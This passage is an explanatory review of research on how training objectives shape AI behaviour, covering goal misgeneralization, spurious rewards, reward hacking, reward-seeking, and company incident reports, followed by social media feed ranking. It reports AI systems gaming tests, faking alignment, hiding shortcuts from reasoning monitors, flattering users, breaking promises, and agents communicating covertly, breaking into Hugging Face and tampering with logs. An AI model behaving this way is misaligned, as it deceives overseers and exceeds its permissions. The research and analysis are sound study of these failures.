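Getting the coin and running right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues then kept the reward but placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, which made the agents far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere. But agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still relied on its location when the cheese moved around within that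 corner, until the region became quite large.

In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where picking up every key made sense. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

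Moving the coin changes the environment, and the version of the sufficiency claim worth testing takes the environment as given, so these results do not refute it by themselves. The problem for sufficiency lies in the original training levels, where the objective and the environment together allowed at least two goals, and something in the learner determined which one it acquired. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its reward had made colour more important than shape.

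Different parts of one agent can learn different goals from the same reward. In the CoinRun agents, the "critic", which estimated how much reward lay ahead, learned to value the end wall, while the "actor", which chose the moves, learned to go right. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

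Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much an agent's earlier training still affects its behaviour after its objective changes. Their agents earned 1 point for reaching a coloured shape in a maze and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Twelve agents learned to seek a single object, and another 96 learned to seek one object, then learned to seek a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes the agent had never encountered.

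The agents' choices were orderly enough that a single score for each object, like a chess rating, predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. But the scores reflected all of an agent's training. Preferences for features of the first goal persisted after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked those features. If both goals were red, the agent's preference for red grew stronger, and its preference for the second goal's shape was much weaker than if the goals had been different colours. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences significantly. Two agents could finish training on the same objective with different preferences because their earlier training differed.

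Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, whereas the agent trained on the yellow line followed colour, so a learner's built-in tendencies evidently depend on details of the set-up. Brown and Young could still predict an agent's preferences fairly well from its training history, using a model with only a few adjustable numbers, which means the tendencies are not arbitrary. It is unknown whether anything so simple would work for a large language model.

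### Changing only the random seed

A neural network usually starts training from random numbers, which the computer generates from a "seed" that the engineer can change. Changing only the seed gives the cleanest comparison between networks trained on the same objective.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier with the same data and loss but a different random seed for each. On ordinary test photos, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like its training data but may behave very differently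 on other data.

On average, two copies also gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photos, even though their accuracy was nearly identical. Like the capped recommender, this result counts against sufficiency as a general rule.

Some of this disagreement may arise because a classifier with 24% errors has not finished optimising, and two perfect classifiers would agree on every photo. The members of a stronger set, which reached 86.2% accuracy, disagreed on only 6.4% of the photos, which gives this explanation some support. But they had all started from the same pretrained model, which may explain part of their agreement. They still disagreed on 25% of the images in a test that showed familiar objects in unusual settings.

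Seeds can also affect social bias and the accuracy of medical diagnosis. D'Amour and colleagues trained a language model five times from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version twenty times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers also measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation matched the real share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so models with nearly the same accuracy relied on stereotypes to quite different degrees. In a set of ten models for detecting eye disease, accuracy varied more from seed to seed on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

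Langosco and colleagues, on the other hand, found that their agents misgeneralised in the same way across several seeds. Underspecification therefore doesn't always produce varied behaviour. If one possible solution is much easier to learn than the others, every run may converge on it.

Newer language models are also sensitive to the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes fine-tuning five copies of each model on each dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 on a measure of harmfulness, depending on the seed. Some of that spread may come from randomness in how the model generates its answers rather than from training.

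### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

If the starting model can matter as much as it did in the mazes, a bad reward may sometimes improve a model nearly as much as a good one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning with several different rewards, and measured its improvement on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

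| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen's answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones. The same rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Meta's Llama3 and the open research model OLMo2. Changing the objective made a modest difference to Qwen's score, much smaller than the effect of changing the starting model.

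Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the learning algorithm, GRPO. It has the model answer each question several times, then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards are random, these increases and decreases should cancel out. But GRPO also "clips" its updates, so it stops adjusting a word's probability once it has changed by a set proportion. Suppose the limit is 20%. For a word with a 90% probability, clipping stops the decreases at 72% but never stops the increases, because a 20% rise would take the probability to 108%. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely words even more likely. In this case they strengthened Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code without running it, and the share of answers that used such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

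Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test, a case made in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for a Llama model. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from spurious rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent maths competition.

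Contamination is a puzzling explanation for the gains, because a model that had memorised the answers should have scored well before the extra training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training causes the model to start using answers it had already memorised. The reported starting scores may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several papers, including that of Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's maths models are highly sensitive to prompt format, so part of an apparent gain could come from learning to cope with an awkward prompt.

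*Checking the Checkers* describes a third camp, which argues that clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that the gains also appear in strong models outside the Qwen family. The studies use different prompts, models and clipping rules, and the review concludes that the question is open.

A newer experiment separates the effect of the starting model from the effect of the answers it produces in training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training two starting models on identical written answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. In a further test, the training questions were strings of random tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Adding an ordinary instruction to solve a maths problem led to a sharply different result from the random tokens alone, although the reward carried no information about correctness in either case.

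The objective still mattered on the clean benchmark, where the model could not rely on answers it already had. The explanations differ on what Qwen had learned before the training, but in each one the effect of the reward depends on that earlier learning.

Starting models also differ in how easily they learn to game their objective. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with faulty checking programs, which a model could exploit in 26 ways. Its paper *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to train Qwen 3 models to exploit such faults by reinforcement learning. The models learned to do so very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

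The group then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, and tested them on the other 13 types. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded on about 35% of the problems. Despite this similar ability and the same training examples, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems without being asked, and Qwen under 5%. *Checking the Checkers* cites a related result in which a Llama model resisted gaming even after researchers had primed it to game, whereas Qwen models of similar size did not, so how prone a model family is to gaming seems to depend on the set-up.

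### The same reward under a different prompt

The wording of the training prompts can change what a model learns from the same reward. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as attempting sabotage and faking agreement with its developers' aims.

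The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, adding a line to the training prompt that described the cheating as acceptable. The scoring code stayed the same and the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the wider misbehaviour. Without the line, each rewarded cheat also goes against the designers' wishes, so training may strengthen a general willingness to act against them. Adding the line makes cheating a way of following instructions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, similarly explain the effect as narrowing the gap between what designers intend and what training rewards. They add that the method works only partially and can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

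How well inoculation prompting works can also depend on the random seed. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on risky advice, with no safeguard, pushed bad behaviour close to its maximum both on that task and on unrelated questions. Inoculation prompting helped, but in at least one run the bad behaviour still spread to prompts without the inoculating line. A rival method, which trains the model on extra documents before reinforcement learning, kept bad behaviour low in every run with its best set of documents. Narrower sets only slowed the spread.

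*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes a model that gamed coding tests more often after being trained only on honest answers. Researchers prompted the model to game the tests, discarded every answer that did so, and trained it on the rest with the prompt removed. The written reasoning that accompanied the honest answers discussed gaming more than usual, and the model evidently learned from the reasoning as well as the answers. Checking only the final answers would not have revealed the problem in the training data.

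*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025) uses this mechanism to reduce misbehaviour. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then treats them as replies to a prompt that permits it. The model thus learns to behave well even when its instructions permit misbehaviour. In tests with flawed rewards, this reduced flattery and code written only to pass a faulty test, with no change to the rewards.

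A critic who knows only that a company rewards passing tests could not predict whether its model will stop at cheating on tests or go on to sabotage. A defender of sufficiency might count the prompt as part of the environment, but the environment would then include every sentence the model reads in training.

### Whether a trained system pursues reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training on a reward generally doesn't produce a system that has reward as its goal. Most arguments about dangerous objectives assume that it does. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. He expects agents trained by common methods to have other primary goals.

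Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens computations about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it has no particular motive to do so, because training has never strengthened a desire for button presses. It may even have a motive not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor.

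Some theorems show that a learning algorithm will end up with the policy that earns the most reward if it explores very thoroughly. Turner points out that an algorithm guaranteed to find that policy could force a person to become addicted to a drug on the other side of the world that they had never tried. Real learners don't try everything, and one that did would soon destroy itself. Turner also rejects the argument that selecting for high reward must produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for passing on genes and people mostly want other things.

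Commenters accept much of this for simple learners but dispute it for capable ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to do the task, so training will tend to select for reward-seeking. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argues that this advantage should be large when reward and task differ slightly all the time. If human raters have small biases, for example, a model can nearly always do a little better by predicting what the rater will like. Ordinary training seldom favours reward-seeking if the two differ only when an AI seizes control of its own reward.

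Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, would soften Turner's claim to say that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward. An agent that already likes doing its task may avoid situations that would teach it to like reward instead, and other features of the algorithm can favour a policy that earns slightly less. Another objection is that an agent that plans with a model of the world, and chooses actions by predicted reward, will take an action it has never tried if it predicts that the action will bring a large reward. Turner has since limited his essay to methods that learn without such a model.

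But a method of that kind can produce a system that tracks reward. For example, a simple network trained to pull the left of two levers, when only that one pays out, will keep pulling it after the payout moves to the right. If a network with a memory of its recent rewards is trained through many such changes, using the same algorithm and reward, it will learn to switch levers after a few failures without further training.

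As gaming has spread among language models, many people have asked Turner whether the essay was wrong. He answers that it was about reward optimisers, not specification gaming. A model that writes a test's expected results into its code is gaming the specification, whereas a reward optimiser would try to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that computes it. When Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model by gradual steps to alter its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

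Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimiser without deliberate help, but he is less confident than he was in 2022. He had reasoned that an agent would acquire its main goals before it knew anything about reward, as children come to love their friends before they learn about dopamine. Language models, however, have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. They have also read many stories in which clever AIs seek reward, and may come to imitate them. He adds that a model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence, because "to get higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well".

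### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that wants to please its users and a model that wants to please its grader will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing models' beliefs. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and training manuals describing a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents that said the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses double quotes, the measure is essentially

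gap = R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double).

If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero. The documents have to give the grader and users opposing preferences because a model trained only on descriptions of the grader's preferences might attribute them to users too. The documents also never show an AI acting on these preferences, because a model could imitate that behaviour.

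To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version aimed to please. It did less well on three other sets of tasks, where the version meant to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think the extra training had not fully overcome this.

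They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 its abilities, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was compared with the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority they read about. The gap in favour of the grader clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

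Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. In one coding task, a model has to promise its supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the job only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

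| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was either the least honest or the most honest, depending on what it had read about the grader. The gap also widened in a second test, in which a model can falsify a report to regulators.

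When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. This looks like choosing reward over the task, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Turner's essay. But the checkpoint did not tamper with its reward, and Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values approval in itself or as a means to something else. The result supports Christiano's prediction that training will increasingly favour policies that take account of reward, but leaves open whether reward is such models' ultimate goal.

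It also complicates the convergence claim. More training on the same run made behaviour depend more on the grader, as that claim would suggest, but the behaviour followed the model's beliefs about the grader, which came from false documents. Someone can therefore change what a model like this does by changing what it reads, without changing the reward.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning on fake documents may have changed the models in other ways. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. But this repetition can't easily explain why the gap between the two sets was much wider for the late checkpoint.

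Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks judged only by unit tests. Both models were trained with a similar reward and learned to cheat by editing the tests, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became far more attentive to its grader than Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On a question of coding style, the training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. Some of the difference may arise because the documents described OpenAI's grader, which is less relevant to a Kimi model.

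## Case reports from AI companies

Outsiders can rarely experiment on the training of a commercial chatbot, so much of what they know about it comes from reports that companies publish after something has gone wrong. These reports can establish that a behaviour occurred and what the company thinks caused it, but not how common the behaviour is. Companies choose which cases to publish, and nobody counts the training runs in which nothing odd happened. The reports also rarely show what a different objective would have done, because a company repairing a product usually changes several things at once and has little reason to repeat the training with only one of them changed.

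### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

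OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company had built the objective. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate each answer on such things as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

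Two individually harmless changes can do this together. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the candid answer 6 and the flattering one 10.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.5 |

In an invented example, two changes each move a quarter of the weight to users' ratings. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ranked first, but both together put the flattering answer first. OpenAI didn't publish its real weights.

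OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The company had no test for flattery, and the update did well on its standard tests. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. Flattery that pleased people would do well on both. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well. The company was itself acting as an optimiser, selecting the version that users approved of.

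In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This changes the objective, but it may not be enough, since Carroll and colleagues showed that no planning horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. In the later account, OpenAI concentrated on its procedures, promising to test for flattery and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when users' ratings look good.

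Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. OpenAI's explanation requires only that training made agreeable answers more likely, not that the model had approval as a goal.

The case is moderately good evidence that reweighting an objective changes behaviour. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and restoring the old version undid all the changes at once, so the recovery doesn't show which of them caused the flattery. The company also said that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

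OpenAI added that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A flattering answer can do more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone choosing a font. The same behaviour can therefore affect society more as people find new uses for the system.

### A reward that favoured goblins

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. While the company was checking the model's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check those words too. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed.

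The habit didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of goblins rose further. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of this. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI compared how each reward signal had scored answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined, which nobody had intended.

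A slight preference can have a large effect because training applies it repeatedly. Suppose one playful answer in a thousand mentions a goblin, and each round of training raises the odds of a mention by 20%. After 20 rounds, nearly 4% of playful answers would mention one.

OpenAI gave this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of creatures became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt. A model that mentioned goblins only when asked to be nerdy would have scored the same on this reward as one that mentioned them regardless of the prompt. Similarly, the CoinRun agents' training levels did not distinguish reaching the coin from running right. The signals used to score other answers apparently did too little to discourage the habit of mentioning creatures.

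OpenAI thinks that further training then strengthened the habit. Companies often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for further training. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so training on them made the model mention goblins more often. OpenAI searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found more mentions than expected of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

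In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool, and published a command for removing the instruction.

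The reward turned an accidental preference for goblins into a habit that users noticed across a whole product. OpenAI wrote the reward for one personality, but it affected the rest of the model, and the answers it shaped then became training data for a later one. Someone who studied only how OpenAI scored ordinary answers would have found no reason for goblins to appear in them. In the notation B = f(O, A, D, M, E), an old objective can affect a new system through its data, D, even after the designers have replaced the objective. How much of GPT-5.5's habit came from data is uncertain, because the faulty reward may still have been in use when its training began.

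OpenAI had better evidence here than in the GPT-4o case because it compared answers to the same task and traced the difference to one signal. The company did not report running the most direct test, which would be to train the model again without that signal.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers often monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so its figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

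According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

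If the 26% increase means that the model took 26% more shortcuts, the numbers changed roughly as follows for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these figures, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. A developer who judged progress by counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement even though the cheating had got worse.

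The implemented objective made this outcome likely. Suppose an honest attempt earns 6 points on average and a shortcut earns 10, minus 8 if the grader notices it. A model that writes "I'll just copy in the expected result" always gets caught and earns 2 points. If the grader notices only a quarter of unmentioned shortcuts, they earn 8 points on average, more than an honest attempt. Training can then make the model less likely to mention its shortcuts, without the model ever planning to hide anything.

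Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and there the frequency of words about cheating stayed roughly constant. This comparison is the closest that any of these company reports comes to an objective swap, and it makes Google's explanation more convincing than OpenAI's explanation of the flattery. However, it covers only two runs, which may have differed in other ways.

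Google's remedy is to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa present the accident as an example of why. Hiding the reasoning from the grader keeps the reasoning useful for detecting shortcuts, but doesn't make shortcuts rarer. Rogero notes that Bowen Baker and colleagues had already reported in March 2025 that models can learn to obscure their reasoning and keep cheating when developers build a monitor of that reasoning into the training signal.

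The size of the effect may also depend on the starting model. Cheng points out that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. If this control makes it easier for a model to learn to leave things out of its reasoning, the same mistaken penalty might have had less effect on another company's model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills on ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a sealed-off computer, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, which summarises the independent report METR published in August.

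As far as METR could tell, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. It reached this conclusion after two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. Agents that needed only the answers would have had little reason to spend days studying the scoring program. The behaviour resembles that of the late o3 checkpoint, which did whatever it believed its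 grader rewarded.

The information agents are looking for affects what a company should protect. If they are looking for the answers, the company can hide those better, but if they are looking for information about the scoring, any computer that might hold it is a possible target, including one that belongs to somebody else.

The investigators had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined had been falsified. OpenAI also had the right to redact the report, although the investigators stated that, apart from cases they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions (introduction reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

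Rogero argues that earlier training was part of the cause, because it had rewarded OpenAI's models for looking for exploits together. For more than two months, the models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems, first to pass messages and later to act with an administrator's powers. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. It removed their access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Rogero's explanation is plausible, since a successful exploit raises the score, but nobody has published a comparison with similar models that never had the opportunity.

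The repairs worked for only a few days before the agents found another way to communicate. OpenAI had changed the environment but kept models that had already learned to work around it. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, to find out what motivated the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to OpenAI. Estimating how often agents behave this way would also require a count of the evaluations that went as planned.

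Around 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack, and at least one refused because it judged the plan malicious. Agents under the same evaluation therefore acted differently, but this is only weak evidence against the sufficiency claim, because the agents may have had different tasks and some may never have read about the plan.

### Which behaviours the objective would have predicted

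All of these behaviours are easier to explain afterwards than they were to foresee, so a fairer question is what someone could have forecast from the objective before training or testing began.

| Case | What the objective would have suggested | What else a forecaster needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | More agreeable answers | The weights on the reward signals, and how the other changes would add up |
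| Goblins | More playful language | Which words the reward happened to favour, and where the model's answers would be reused |
| Google's training run | Less open discussion of shortcuts | That the penalty covered the written reasoning |
| Hugging Face | Attempts to fool the scoring program | That the agents could communicate and reach other companies' computers |

Google's training run was the most predictable of the four, but only to someone who knew the implemented objective. The stated objective was to discourage shortcuts, so anyone relying on it would have expected fewer of them. Even the people running the training could not have predicted the result correctly until they noticed the accident.

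The direction of the change in GPT-4o was foreseeable. Williams and colleagues had already trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up ratings and seen it tell people what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time. They knew the full objective and still released the update, so knowing the direction of the change was evidently not enough to predict its size.

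Reading the objective would have helped least with the goblins. Rogero describes the Nerdy reward as a reward model, so its preferences were not written down as a rule that somebody could read. An engineer could have looked for odd preferences by comparing the scores of answers with and without each word in the dictionary. But if the test raised a false alarm once in a thousand times, a search of 50,000 words would flag about 50 harmless ones. The engineer would still have had to guess that "goblin" was the word that mattered, and that it would spread to answers the reward never scored.

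Tests had already found leading models exploiting their scoring rules, so a case like the one at Hugging Face was predictable. Its scale and target were not predictable, because they also depended on the weak sandboxes that LeCun criticised.

Researchers are trying to make such forecasts rely less on guesswork. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which pressures in training make a given trait more common. A method like this, applied during a training run, might have detected the goblins while they were still rare, if someone had thought to measure them.

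## Field experiments on social media feeds

Changing only the objective is easier on a social media platform than in chatbot training, because anyone who can reorder the feed can rank it differently for a random group of users and then survey them.

### How a feed scores posts

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent. Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, describes how this usually works. A fast program first cuts the available posts down to a few hundred. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to like each one, comment on it or share it, mainly from how similar users responded to similar posts. Facebook's score for a post has been roughly

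score = affinity × [w₁P(like) + w₂P(comment) + w₃P(reshare) + …]

where each P is a predicted probability, each w is a weight that engineers choose, and affinity reflects the user's ties to whoever posted. The feed shows the highest-scoring posts first, after some adjustments for variety.

Engagement is a proxy for what a platform's managers may care about, such as advertising revenue or keeping users happy for years. They can measure whether a user clicked on a post, but not how much a single post in that user's feed contributes to either goal. Even clicks are hard to predict for any one person, and on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts. Predictions are much more accurate across large groups.

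Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues that the effects of a social media feed come from its design and its users' behaviour together. He rejects both the view that people on Twitter are simply too negative and the view that its algorithm is to blame for rewarding negativity. He compares platforms to road traffic, where adding a road can slow everyone down. On a platform, users, the ranking algorithm and the people who write posts all respond to one another. For example, American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

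This is a form of the several-causes claim in which the causes also change one another. It is more a way of thinking than a tested result, since Narayanan himself says researchers are nowhere near able to observe and explain all these feedback loops.

### Facebook's new formula

In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions". Its stated aim was to show people more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands. The objective it implemented was a score like the one above, which gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. Narayanan pieced the score together from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

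By 2019 Facebook had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Posts that provoked outrage and division were reaching more people, the opposite of what the company had intended. In 2020 it cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 but kept the weight on comments high.

An invented example shows why this correction might not have been enough. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who see a holiday photo, 200 like it, 10 comment and 1 reshares it. Of every 1,000 who see an angry political post, 50 like it, 20 comment and 10 reshare it. Each like counts for 1 point.

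| Weights | Holiday photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Comment 15, reshare 30 | 380 | 650 |
| Comment 15, reshare 1.5 | 352 | 365 |
| Comment 5, reshare 1.5 | 252 | 165 |

Cutting the reshare weight removes most of the political post's lead, but the post still ranks first because it attracts more comments. Narayanan suspects that something like this happened, though the leaked documents mostly end too early to check. Some publishers already knew how to exploit comments. A former social media producer for Fox News said that the team deliberately posted divisive content to attract them.

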